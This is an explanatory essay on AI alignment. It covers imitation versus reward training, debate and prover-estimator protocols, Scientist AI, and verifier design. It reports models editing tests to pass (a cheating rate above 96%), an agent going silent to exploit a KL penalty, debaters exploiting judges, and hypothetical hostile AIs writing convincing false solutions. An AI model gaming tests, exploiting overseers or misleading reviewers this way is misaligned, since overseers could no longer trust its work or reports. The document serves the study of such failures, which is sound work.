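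Training a model to imitate honest reports penalises it for hiding failures, which training on approval rewarded. In the earlier example, an agent that succeeded 60% of the time and hid its failures scored 1.0, while an honest one scored 0.6. Suppose a model instead learns to predict the reports of workers who succeed 60% of the time and report honestly, and it can't tell in advance which jobs will fail. Its average loss is 0.67 nats per report if it assigns success a probability of 60%, and 1.85 nats if it assigns 99%.

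The outputs of generative systems also stay close to what people have produced. A perfect imitator would take each harmful action about as often as its demonstrators did, and people have some experience of how often that is.

Both advantages require pure imitation and plain sampling, and developers have strong reasons to add something more.

### What imitation copies

A model trained to imitate its data reproduces the faults in that data as well as the strengths. If one in ten demonstrations involves cheating, a perfect imitator will cheat one time in ten. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that ordinary human moral failings or instincts for self-preservation could be dangerous in a system that runs many copies of itself in parallel.

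Imitation can also produce false reports without any pressure to deceive. Suppose a model has learned from the honest workers above but succeeds at only 30% of the jobs. When there is no sign of failure in the log, it will still report success about 60% of the time, because that is how often the workers would have reported it.

Imitation also gives little reason to expect a model to do better work than its demonstrators, which is why developers add a reward. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) compared imitation, reward and a combination of the two. In one task, a model had to combine three or four whole numbers to reach a target. It received a blank solution file and a test file, and had to return the completed solution with the test unchanged. The training reward came from running the returned solution against the returned test, so a model could pass by editing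 the test. The researchers measured true accuracy with the original test.

The researchers first trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, on demonstrations written by another AI model, 10% of which cheated. This imitator rarely cheated, but its accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they trained it further using only the reward for passing the test, it stopped doing the arithmetic and edited the test instead. Its cheating rate stayed above 96% even when they added a penalty for moving away from the imitator, at both strengths they tried.

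The combined method adds a discriminator, a second model that learns to tell demonstrations from the first model's outputs. The reward for an output $y$ is

$$R(y) = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ passes}] \times D(y)$$

where $D(y)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that $y$ is a demonstration. With this reward, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as when the researchers trained a model on the original test, and the hacking rate was 1%.

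Damani and colleagues suggest that once hacking becomes common, the discriminator recognises it as the model's work. An ideal discriminator outputs $D = \rho/(\rho+\pi)$, where $\rho$ and $\pi$ are how often the demonstrators and the model produce a given kind of output. If 10% of demonstrations and 90% of the model's passing answers are hacks, a hack scores 0.1 and an honest solution 0.9. But if the model hacks less often than the demonstrators did, the same formula gives hacks the higher score. The formula therefore can't explain a hacking rate as low as 1%, which may depend on details of the training run.

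The combination also helped on two other tasks. In repairing short programs, it raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept edits about as small as human ones. The test reward alone led the model to rewrite whole programs. In story writing, a reward from an AI judge made more than half of the stories ominous, compared with 10% of human stories. Stories from the combined method won 22% of comparisons with human stories, up from 2%, and stayed closer to the human range of styles.

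These results support using demonstrations to restrain a flawed reward. But the method needs both good demonstrations and a reward worth pursuing, and the researchers note that this kind of training can be unstable. If the method were applied to research plans, a discriminator could learn what expert plans look like without learning which ones are sound.

### When selected outputs become training data

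Developers often train models on selected outputs from other models. The training step is imitation, but the selection has already shaped the data. Suppose a developer samples a model's outputs, keeps the higher-rated half, trains a new model to imitate them, and repeats this ten times. If each model imitates perfectly and the ratings stay consistent, the last model samples from the top 1/1,024 of the original distribution, even though no single step looks like strong optimisation.

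The earlier case of the "nerdy" personality shows how a preference can spread this way. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company later found that the personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which works out at about 78 times as many mentions per response as in other responses. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, the personality's reward tended to favour outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" over other outputs for the same task.

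OpenAI applied this reward only when the model was told to be nerdy, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that instruction. Model outputs then went into the examples that later models learned to imitate. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many goblins and gremlins, along with a suspicious number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI retired the nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to its coding tool. A developer therefore can't assume that a model is free of reward pressure just because its latest training stage was imitation.

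### Asking for an output that succeeded

Users can also apply selection through the prompt. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats a language model as a predictor of the text that the world would produce. The user writes the beginning of a document and the model predicts the rest, so a user who wants excellent work writes a beginning that makes an excellent continuation likely. For example, given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5 wrote that there was no single solution. When the title also presented the document as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, the model wrote that the report contained a full solution. The new title changed what kind of document was likely, but it gave no assurance that the solution worked.

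Conditioning a generative model on success has the same effect as sampling from it and discarding the failures. Asking for a one-in-a-million result therefore applies strong selection, even if the user draws only one sample.

A prompt can specify only what would appear in a document, such as praise for a plan, and not whether the plan is sound. Suppose one research plan in 1,000 is brilliant, and reviewers call half of the brilliant plans and one in 200 of the others brilliant. A perfect predictor asked for a plan that reviewers called brilliant would produce a truly brilliant one about one time in 11. The other ten times, it would produce a plan that misleads reviewers. This would happen even without training on approval, because the prompt itself selects for plans that reviewers approve of.

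*Conditioning Predictive Models* raises a more speculative worry. The more impressive the work a user asks for, the more likely it is, given the model's data, that the predicted author is an AI system, which might be trying to manipulate its readers. Similarly, a record of an exceptionally strong chess game would almost certainly have come from human players in 1990 but from a computer in 2022.

Suppose a model assigns a one-in-a-million chance that human researchers will solve some problem within a year, and a one-in-100,000 chance that a hostile and very capable AI already exists and would publish a convincing false solution. If an apparent solution appears, the hostile AI is ten times as likely as the researchers to have written it, so the model would usually predict the AI's text. Even a model that isn't very capable could do harm this way, by roughly imitating a manipulative text.

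The paper considers several precautions, including limiting requests to work at or below human level. These requests are the safest because people could plausibly have produced the work. Developers could also split a hard problem into smaller requests, each of which a human could plausibly have answered. But they could not safely feed each answer into the next request, because a large body of research that appears suddenly is evidence of an AI author.

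Despite these problems, the paper regards careful conditioning as the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from such models. Its examples come from models that are several years old, and it reports no case of a model imitating a hostile superintelligence. The argument also assumes that a language model is a predictor of this kind, which may stop being true after further training. The point about reviewers requires only an accurate predictor of text in which bad work is sometimes praised.

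### Why staying close to an imitator may not be enough

One compromise is to train an agent for reward but penalise it for departing from a model that imitates trusted people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this may not restrain a capable agent, because the model only approximates those people.

Suppose an administrator never deletes backups, and an imitator gives deletion a probability of 1/1,000 because it has seen too little data to rule deletion out. The administrator's KL divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so the imitation is excellent. An agent that also deletes backups one time in 1,000 has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the administrator, who never deletes them.

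An agent can exploit the imitator's uncertainty much further in unfamiliar situations, where many guesses about the demonstrator fit the data equally well. Let $w$ be the weight that the imitator $\xi$ gives to the hypothesis that the demonstrator will follow some policy $\pi^*$ from now on. The imitator's probability for any sequence of actions is then at least $w$ times that of $\pi^*$, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \xi) \le \log\frac{1}{w}$$

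If $w$ is one in a million, the agent can follow $\pi^*$ indefinitely with a total penalty of at most 13.8 nats. Most of the penalty comes at the start, because each action that fits the hypothesis raises the probability the imitator assigns to further such actions.

Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised imitator that gives more weight to hypotheses that a short computer program can express. One such hypothesis is that the demonstrator will behave as usual until a certain kind of event first occurs, and will then do whatever earns the most reward. The program is short if the event and the reward are simple to describe, and it fits all the data so far because the event hasn't happened yet. More data rules out hypotheses about events that have since occurred, but the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred becomes more complicated only extremely slowly.

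To test whether something similar happens in practice, the researchers trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral was both the student and the imitator. The agent earned up to 1 point for each student reply, depending on how positive the reply's tone was. The agent's KL divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation could not exceed a fixed budget.

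With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5 points. The teacher used much of its budget to establish the silence and almost none to continue it. It also removed blank lines to fit more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it did the same, but less reliably. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the untrained model's teaching in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat teachers and 85% with the 10-nat teachers.

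Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would respond to a student with repeated silence. If they are right, the 10-nat agent diverged from real teachers by more than 10 nats, although it stayed within 10 nats of the model imitating them. Longer conversations with the same total budget did not make the silence rarer, so a small average divergence per word provides little reassurance.

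The experiment supports only part of the theory. The agent found a simple behaviour that the imitator had not ruled out, but it did not wait for a new kind of event or do anything dangerous. Real language models also differ greatly from the idealised imitator. Still, the 96% hacking rate that Damani and colleagues found under a KL penalty is consistent with the theory.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which keeps every sufficiently plausible model of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose one model assigns a 90% probability to the administrator restarting a new machine and 10% to wiping it, while another assigns 100% to restarting. The pessimistic imitator restarts with 90% probability, never wipes, and asks for help the remaining 10% of the time. If the true model of the demonstrator is among those it keeps, requiring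 an agent to stay close to this imitator is at least as strict as requiring it to stay close to the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to approximate the imitator with a practical amount of computation, and an agent held this close to human behaviour might be unable to do much of what a more capable system could.

### Giving an agent the goal and not the grader

Besides sampling, another proposed alternative to maximising a score is an agent that values the intended outcome directly. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues against aligning agents to evaluations of plans. In the design he criticises, an actor looks for plans that a grader will rate as highly as possible. Such a system works against itself, because the actor has as much reason to find plans that fool the grader as to find good ones. An agent that cared directly about making diamonds, for example, would have no reason to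 fool a grader. If it was unsure whether slightly impure stones counted as diamonds, it would try to avoid mistakes in its own idea of a diamond, since those mistakes would lead it to make fewer diamonds.

Rohin Shah replies that this compares the agents in isolation. He argues that designers may instil a slightly wrong idea of a diamond just as they may build a slightly wrong grader, and in either case a capable agent will pursue things that score well by its own standard and badly by theirs. He also sees an advantage in graders, because an evaluator who isn't sure whether diamonds or sapphires are better can favour plans that give her time to decide, whereas designers who instil a goal have to choose beforehand. He considers it an open question which approach is better.

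A defender of Turner's view answered that an agent with a slightly wrong goal has no particular incentive to widen the gap between its goal and the designers'. It would still have a reason to stop them from correcting it. Turner's distinction matters most for unverifiable objectives, because an agent that wants the right thing has no motive to hide failures. But designers would have to know which goal the agent had learned, and the coin-collecting agent described earlier shows that good behaviour in training is not enough to tell them.

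### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who co-authored Cohen and colleagues' paper, is also the lead author of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the available data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions with probabilities. While an ordinary language model predicts what a person would say next, the Scientist AI is meant to estimate how likely a statement is to be true and to treat what people say as evidence to be explained.

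The Scientist AI would keep several theories when the data do not show which is correct. Suppose it is estimating the risk that an agent's proposed action will cause harm. Under one theory, which has a probability of 90%, the risk is 0.1%. Under another, which has a probability of 10%, the risk is 30%. The combined estimate is $0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.3$, or about 3.1%. A system that used only its most probable theory would report 0.1% and might let the action through. Bengio and colleagues want to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks actions whose estimated risk is too high, and also as an aid to human scientists.

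They suggest asking the system for predictions about a world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence, to keep it from steering events through its answers. They also claim that its training objective has a single best solution, so more computing power should bring it closer to the right probabilities, whereas more power can make a reward maximiser better at exploiting its reward.

In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio extended the plan, saying that the predictor could also serve as the basis for an agent. The predictor would estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal, and the agent's policy would be derived from these estimates. Bengio said that the safety guarantees carry over, but he had not yet published the mathematics. If the agent takes the action with the best estimate, it will tend to choose actions that the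 predictor overrates, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law again. The agent's safety would then depend on how well the predictor accounts for its own errors.

Critics doubt even the version without goals. Raymond D, a commenter on the 2025 paper, thinks it draws too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. For example, a program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays the move it rates highest. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* also expects the system to have the same kind of alignment failures as agentic AI. Even if these objections are right, a training signal that depends only on a system's answers may still be less likely to produce a dangerous agent than one that depends on the long-term effects of those answers in the world. Raymond D accepts that the proposals probably push systems away from agency, but expects most of the safeguards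 to fail at superhuman levels of ability.

Bengio's organisation, LawZero, had raised about $35 million at the time of the interview, but a frontier-scale version of its method would need billions. Critics think it may arrive too late to matter. Wiblin asked why companies weren't investing more if the method could match or exceed current models. Bengio answered that competition keeps them focused on small improvements to what they already do.

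For unverifiable objectives, the hardest problem is probably that several theories can fit all the data but conflict on something nobody has observed. A well-calibrated system would then report that the answer is uncertain. That is much better than a confident falsehood, but users would still lack an answer.

### Sampled work still needs checking

Suppose a model perfectly imitates expert research plans, 30% of which are sound. Then 30% of the model's plans will also be sound, and users will find it no easier to tell which ones than if experts had written them.

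The user gets some benefit from an imitator, because its unsound plans haven't been selected for looking sound. In one of the experiments by Wen and colleagues described earlier, evaluators approved 41% of a model's wrong answers before it was trained on a flawed reward and 65% afterwards. If reviewers approved unsound plans at those rates and sound ones 80% of the time, about 46% of the approved plans would be sound with the imitator and about 35% with a model trained for approval, so most approved plans would be unsound in both cases.

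## Can hard-to-check work be made checkable?

A formal proof, like a completed Sudoku grid, is much easier to check than to find. It is written so that a program can confirm every step, and the program may take only seconds to check a proof that took years to find. If all research were this easy to check, people could supervise agents that were much better at research than they are.

Checking work is sometimes harder than doing it. Leike gives two examples in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and signing one's name is much easier than working out whether a given scribble is one's signature. An audience member pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round, because anyone can verify one but only the holder of a secret key can produce it. How hard work is to check therefore depends partly on what evidence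 people arrange for it to leave.

Even when work can be checked, someone has to put in the effort to check it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who hands a task to an AI system and decides how much effort to spend checking the result. The benefit of checking is proportional to how often the system is wrong. If its error rate falls from 35% to 5%, the same effort catches a seventh as many errors, and the worker may sensibly stop checking. In the model, the worker can stop abruptly, and the employer may be worse off as a result.

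### Can people evaluate alignment research?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers hope to hand much of this research to AI, so it is the field where it matters most whether research is easier to check than to do. Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, described this plan in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). Developers would build a system just capable and trustworthy enough to speed up alignment research, then use it to help align more capable systems. Leike finds it a lot easier to judge whether an alignment idea is promising than to come up with a good one, and asks what the best of 100 or a million ideas from a future model would look like.

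That is best-of-n with a human reviewer as the proxy. In the discussion of the post, John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, objected that selecting proposals that look promising to a reviewer also selects proposals that fool the reviewer. Paul Christiano replied that this depends on the field. He said that recognising good work is far easier than producing it in mathematics, physics and computer science, but not much easier in some fields that rest on complicated judgements. He put alignment research somewhere in the middle. Wentworth answered that evaluation is easy in the first three fields because they have robust definitions of what they study, which alignment research doesn't have yet. Christiano thought that people could also recognise a robust definition more easily than invent one.

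Another commenter illustrated Wentworth's worry with numbers. If $2^{200}$ possible documents look like promising alignment proposals to a reviewer, and $2^{100}$ of them are correct, then a promising document picked at random is correct with probability $2^{-100}$, which is practically zero. A longer review would help, but perhaps not enough. One guess in the discussion was that $2^{250}$ documents would convince an expert who thought for a day, and $2^{150}$ would still convince one who thought for five years.

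Christiano objected that the same count would imply that human researchers hardly ever write anything both persuasive and correct. He agreed that fooling people is easier than doing good work when they evaluate it briefly, but he thought good work soon becomes easier with long evaluations and well-informed critics. Wentworth answered that people who write a proposal can observe and trust the process that produced it, as well as the result. Someone else added that human proposals contain honest mistakes but are unlikely to have been selected for looking right while being wrong. This seems correct, and it limits what the count can show, because neither a researcher nor a model that imitates researchers picks evenly from all persuasive documents. The count better describes a system that searches very widely for documents people will approve.

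Wei Dai, who has worked on cryptography, doubted that people are good judges even of human proposals. He thought they are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, and cited the history of philosophy and cryptography. He guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took about a tenth of the effort people had spent learning to recognise a good cipher, including finding the kinds of attack it must resist. Christiano saw "basically no question" that recognising good cryptosystems is easier than generating them. The two seem to be counting different things, since Dai includes the effort of becoming a competent judge and Christiano considers people who are already competent. Dai's way of counting is probably more relevant to a young field such as alignment research.

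Leike conceded that people probably could not learn, unaided, to reject every bad alignment proposal. They would not need to recognise every good one, because if they accept only one good proposal in ten and no bad ones, developers can have the model write ten times as many. Extra proposals do not help if reviewers accept bad ones. Leike was more optimistic about reviewers who have AI assistance. He also argued that if people can't evaluate alignment proposals even with help, proposals written by humans face the same problem, because nobody will know which to adopt.

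*Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* distinguishes alignment research that can be checked by experiment or formal methods from "conceptual" research, which relies more on argument, and predicts that the first kind will be easier to automate. Human evaluation has a better record in physics, biology and computer science than in philosophy or predicting the future. If that is right, much of the disagreement about automating alignment research is about how far safety depends on the conceptual part.

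### How debate works

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the best-known proposal for helping a reviewer. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, each tries to expose the weakest step in the other's case, and a less capable judge decides who wins. Training rewards the winner, in the hope that telling the truth becomes the best strategy.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how this might work for a large change to a program:

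1. One model writes the change, and the other claims that a particular function returns a wrong value for a certain input.
2. The first model traces through the function step by step to defend the value.
3. The second disputes a single step, which calls a software library, and says that the library doesn't behave as claimed.
4. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system uses a different version.
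5. The judge looks up the version.

The judge has settled the dispute without reading most of the code. If each round of a debate halves the part in dispute, 20 rounds are enough to narrow a million-step argument to one step.

Irving and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, debate lets a limited judge settle questions far too complex for the judge to work out alone. A judge with a polynomial amount of computing time (an amount that grows only moderately with the size of the question) can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which contains the questions a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. A judge who instead reads a proof from a single adviser can settle only questions in NP, the Sudoku-like class mentioned earlier. Suppose the question is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A full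 winning strategy needs a reply to everything the opponent might do, so it may be too long to write down, but two perfect players can settle the question by playing one game in front of the judge.

The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge is right about the last step. A serious problem is that real debaters may know an argument is wrong but be unable to find the mistake.

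### Flaws that nobody can find

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two huge primes. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that the number has factors, but no known method finds them in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which, so they have to guess which one to dispute. The dishonest debater then divides that range into ten again. The honest debater will almost certainly dispute a true claim eventually, and lose.

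In what researchers call an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into hard ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that such arguments emerged naturally in earlier experiments with debate. The judge can't reject every argument in which nobody finds a flaw, because that would rule out correct arguments too.

One earlier remedy requires debaters to write out the whole argument in a form a person could check. An honest debater with limited computing power can then always win, but the requirement gives up the main advantage of debate. In the software example, the first model would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

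In prover-estimator debate, the prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and the estimator says how likely each one is to be true. The prover then chooses a subclaim whose probability it says is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a human judges the last one. If the estimator gives a claim the probability $\hat p$, the prover earns, apart from a scaling factor,

$$a\,(z - \hat p)$$

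Here $a$ is 1 if the prover said the probability was too low and −1 if it said too high. In the last round, $z$ is 1 if the human finds the claim true and 0 otherwise. In earlier rounds, $z$ is the value implied by the estimator's own probabilities for the next set of subclaims, so the prover can also earn reward by showing that the estimator is inconsistent.

Now suppose that exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% probability of being true. If the prover picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten:

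$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

The prover gains nothing on average by hiding a flaw so well that even the prover can't find it. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't improve on, so it doesn't have to find the flaw either.

The drawback is that the estimator can defeat a correct argument by expressing a little doubt about many subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require correct arguments to be stable. If each subclaim is judged wrongly with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most $\rho\varepsilon$, where $\rho$ is fairly small. In their example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The majority is lost only if a quarter of those favorable studies are overturned, so $\rho$ is 4. If a conclusion instead needs all of its 100 subclaims to be true, $\rho$ is 100, and doubts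 of 1% about each could be enough to overturn it.

Under these assumptions, an honest prover with a stable argument that it fully understands can win against any estimator. An honest estimator can prevent a dishonest prover from profiting on average, even if its argument is unstable. The protocol therefore fails safely, by rejecting some correct arguments.

The guaranteed reward for honesty can be very small. For an argument with $d$ levels of subclaims, it is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, which is 1/4,096 if $\rho$ is 4 and $d$ is 5. The estimator has to keep the gains from dishonesty below that. The proof's upper bound on the estimator's computation grows with the inverse square of that limit, a factor of about 17 million here, and exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level. Real training might need much less. The theorem also assumes that human judgement of the final subclaim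 is correct. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in the main theorem, which three of the authors found and corrected.

### Does debate help real judges?

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer. Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about a text that the judge could not see. Debate helped weaker judges, and it helped more when the researchers selected debaters for persuasiveness. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested tasks in which the judge could see everything. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly, which suggests that some of the earlier gains came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked. Many comparisons were also biased toward debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that researchers assigned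 the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so the judge often heard only an argument for a false answer.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed both advantages. The judge saw the whole problem, and no model had to defend an answer it thought wrong. A proposer solved the problem and argued for its solution, a critic decided whether to agree, and a weaker judge ruled on whether the solution was correct. Consultancy had no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with known answers. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1 score, an average of its F1 scores for recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

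| Tasks | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

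The two smallest differences are not statistically significant. In the first pairing, the gain was only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, it mainly reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges approved, by 7 to 10 points. That is useful for training, because training reinforces the errors that judges accept.

The first two pairings have almost the same gap in solving ability but very different results. Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checks what the critic says. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic and judge were about equally good at recognising wrong solutions. The judges also checked much less once a critic had spoken, and summarised its objection as if it were testimony. This explanation is a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings. Nobody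 has shown that it holds for work without known answers, where it would also be harder to find out whether the critic is better than the judge.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments in which 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each person chose between two statements, read arguments written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic.

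Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate. Among people who questioned a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. In groups that used weighted voting, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The improvement for individuals is encouraging, but guessing would give 50%, and if each experiment had about 100 participants, 57.6% is not clearly better than that. The paper also says that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%, but its own test gives a p-value of 1.0, so this is no evidence of an effect.

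AI judges gave mixed results. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. When similar AI judges discussed a case as a panel, a minority with the right answer switched sides more often than a minority with the wrong one, even if the correct minority had been more confident. In more diverse panels, minorities with the wrong answer switched more often.

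Oversight gets harder as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. Engels and colleagues (2025) studied this in four games, including debate and a task about finding hidden faults in code. They measured ability by Elo rating, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means the stronger player should win about ten times as often as it loses. Elasky and colleagues report that debate had the highest success rate of the four at a given gap, but success fell in every game as the overseen system became stronger. A protocol that works for today's pairs of models may therefore need a stronger overseer later.

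Besides testing debate, researchers have begun to train models with it. Carro and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues (2026) improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning by training debaters with a weaker AI judge, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found less reward hacking with debate training than with ordinary feedback from an AI model. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known documented case of a leading AI developer using such an oversight protocol in production.

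### Critics and weak teachers

A model can also help a reviewer by listing possible flaws, since each one is a narrow claim that is often easier to check than the whole work. Elasky and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2024 in which model-written critiques helped people find mistakes in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. In their own experiment, one critique gave almost all the benefit of debate, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. A single critique is therefore a better first choice because it takes fewer steps, at least when the models are not being trained to win. By the audit condition given earlier, a critic is useful if it raises the detection rate for bad work by more than it raises the false alarm rate for good work. Larger models write better critiques, but they also produce work that is harder to criticise.

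Weak-to-strong training instead accepts that the supervisor will make mistakes. Developers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one, hoping it will learn the intended task without copying the errors. Burns and colleagues (2024) showed that the strong model can outperform the weak model that supervised it. Developers can measure success by how much of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels this training closes. If the weak model scores 60%, a strong model trained on correct labels scores 90%, and the strong model trained on weak labels scores 75%, training has closed half of the gap. The method works best if the supervisor's mistakes look random to the strong model. If people consistently approve persuasive but unsound plans, a strong model can learn to predict that approval, like the reporter described earlier that tells people what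 they would believe.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematics is the clearest success. A proof assistant, such as Lean, Coq or Isabelle, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Ding and colleagues describe systems that train against such a checker, so an incorrect proof gets no reward, however persuasive it is. Some systems that combine language models with formal methods have reached medal-winning level at mathematics olympiads. FunSearch has produced new mathematical results in a similar way, by having a language model write programs and keeping those that score well when run.

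Other sciences depend more on how people interpret the evidence. A-Lab, an automated laboratory, was reported to have made dozens of inorganic compounds, but later reviewers questioned whether it had identified them correctly. The ChemCrow paper, which describes a chemistry agent, found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated them.

Even in mathematics, much of the work is still not machine-checked. In October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of AI-written mathematical manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, but OpenAI says others may contain errors. Readers of those still have to check the argument by hand or wait for someone to formalise it.

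A proof assistant also doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that two natural numbers $a$ and $b$ always differ by less than 10, and writes this as $a - b < 10$. If $b$ is never smaller than $a$, Lean will accept a short proof, even if the numbers are a million apart. By the diagnostic question, this objective is misspecified.

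Formalising turns a checking problem back into a specification problem. This often helps, because a theorem may take a few lines to state and thousands to prove, so people have much less to read. They also have to check the definitions the statement relies on, and formalising only works where someone can state the intent precisely. Mathematicians can define a prime number exactly, but nobody has a comparable definition of a sound research plan, which is Wentworth's point about alignment research.

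### Research with a score

Developers can make some research checkable by choosing a question whose answer is a number. Anthropic did this with its automated alignment researchers (August 2026), AI agents whose research it scored. A score lets agents try many ideas and discard those that fail, without an expert reading each one.

The score doesn't measure whether the question was worth asking, and it is weak evidence that the agent's explanation is right. Suppose agents looking for better weak-to-strong training methods are scored on the share of the gap each method closes. An agent could find a method that works only because of a quirk in the test questions and describe it as a general advance. Trying the method on new questions would expose some of these cases. But those questions also need known answers, and the purpose of the research is to supervise models on questions whose answers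 aren't known.

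## What should designers do about each kind of failure?

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team sets three requirements for a verifier. It should be scalable, meaning practical to run on every training attempt. It should be faithful, meaning its verdict reflects everything users want and not just the part that is easiest to test. It should also be robust, meaning its verdict stays accurate even as training pushes the model towards whatever the verifier accepts.

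The team claims that most verifiers meet only two of these. Software tests are scalable and fairly robust but check only a small part of the intent. A language model acting as judge is scalable and can check much more of the intent, but a stronger model can learn to exploit it. Expert review is faithful and robust but doesn't scale. But expert review is probably robust only if the experts have enough time, because models trained by Wen and colleagues misled experienced readers who had three minutes per answer.

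The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so developers have to keep rebuilding their verifiers. When the team trained a model to build web pages, one judge scored pages using only their code and screenshots, and the model learned to raise its scores by writing longer code. A newer judge operates each page in a browser, for example by clicking buttons and filling in forms. With this judge, the model reached higher test scores and its code stayed about the same length.

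The team used an AI agent to grade whole software projects and repeatedly rewrote its instructions. At first the grader often approved code without running it. Later it sometimes repaired the code before grading it, or excused a failed test. Over four versions, the share of cases in which it picked the best of up to four projects rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. That share fell to 59.6% when the team added more detailed rules.

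The team could compare the versions because every project came with its original tests. Rebuilding a verifier requires something more accurate to measure it against. Designers usually have that for a wrong but checkable objective and often lack it for an unverifiable one. (The claim about fixed rewards also has exceptions. A proof assistant works just as well on a stronger model's proofs, provided that the theorem states what people intend.)

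Designers should first ask whether a fully informed evaluator applying the stated objective would still approve the bad behaviour. If so, they need a better objective. If not, they need better evidence or less optimisation.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

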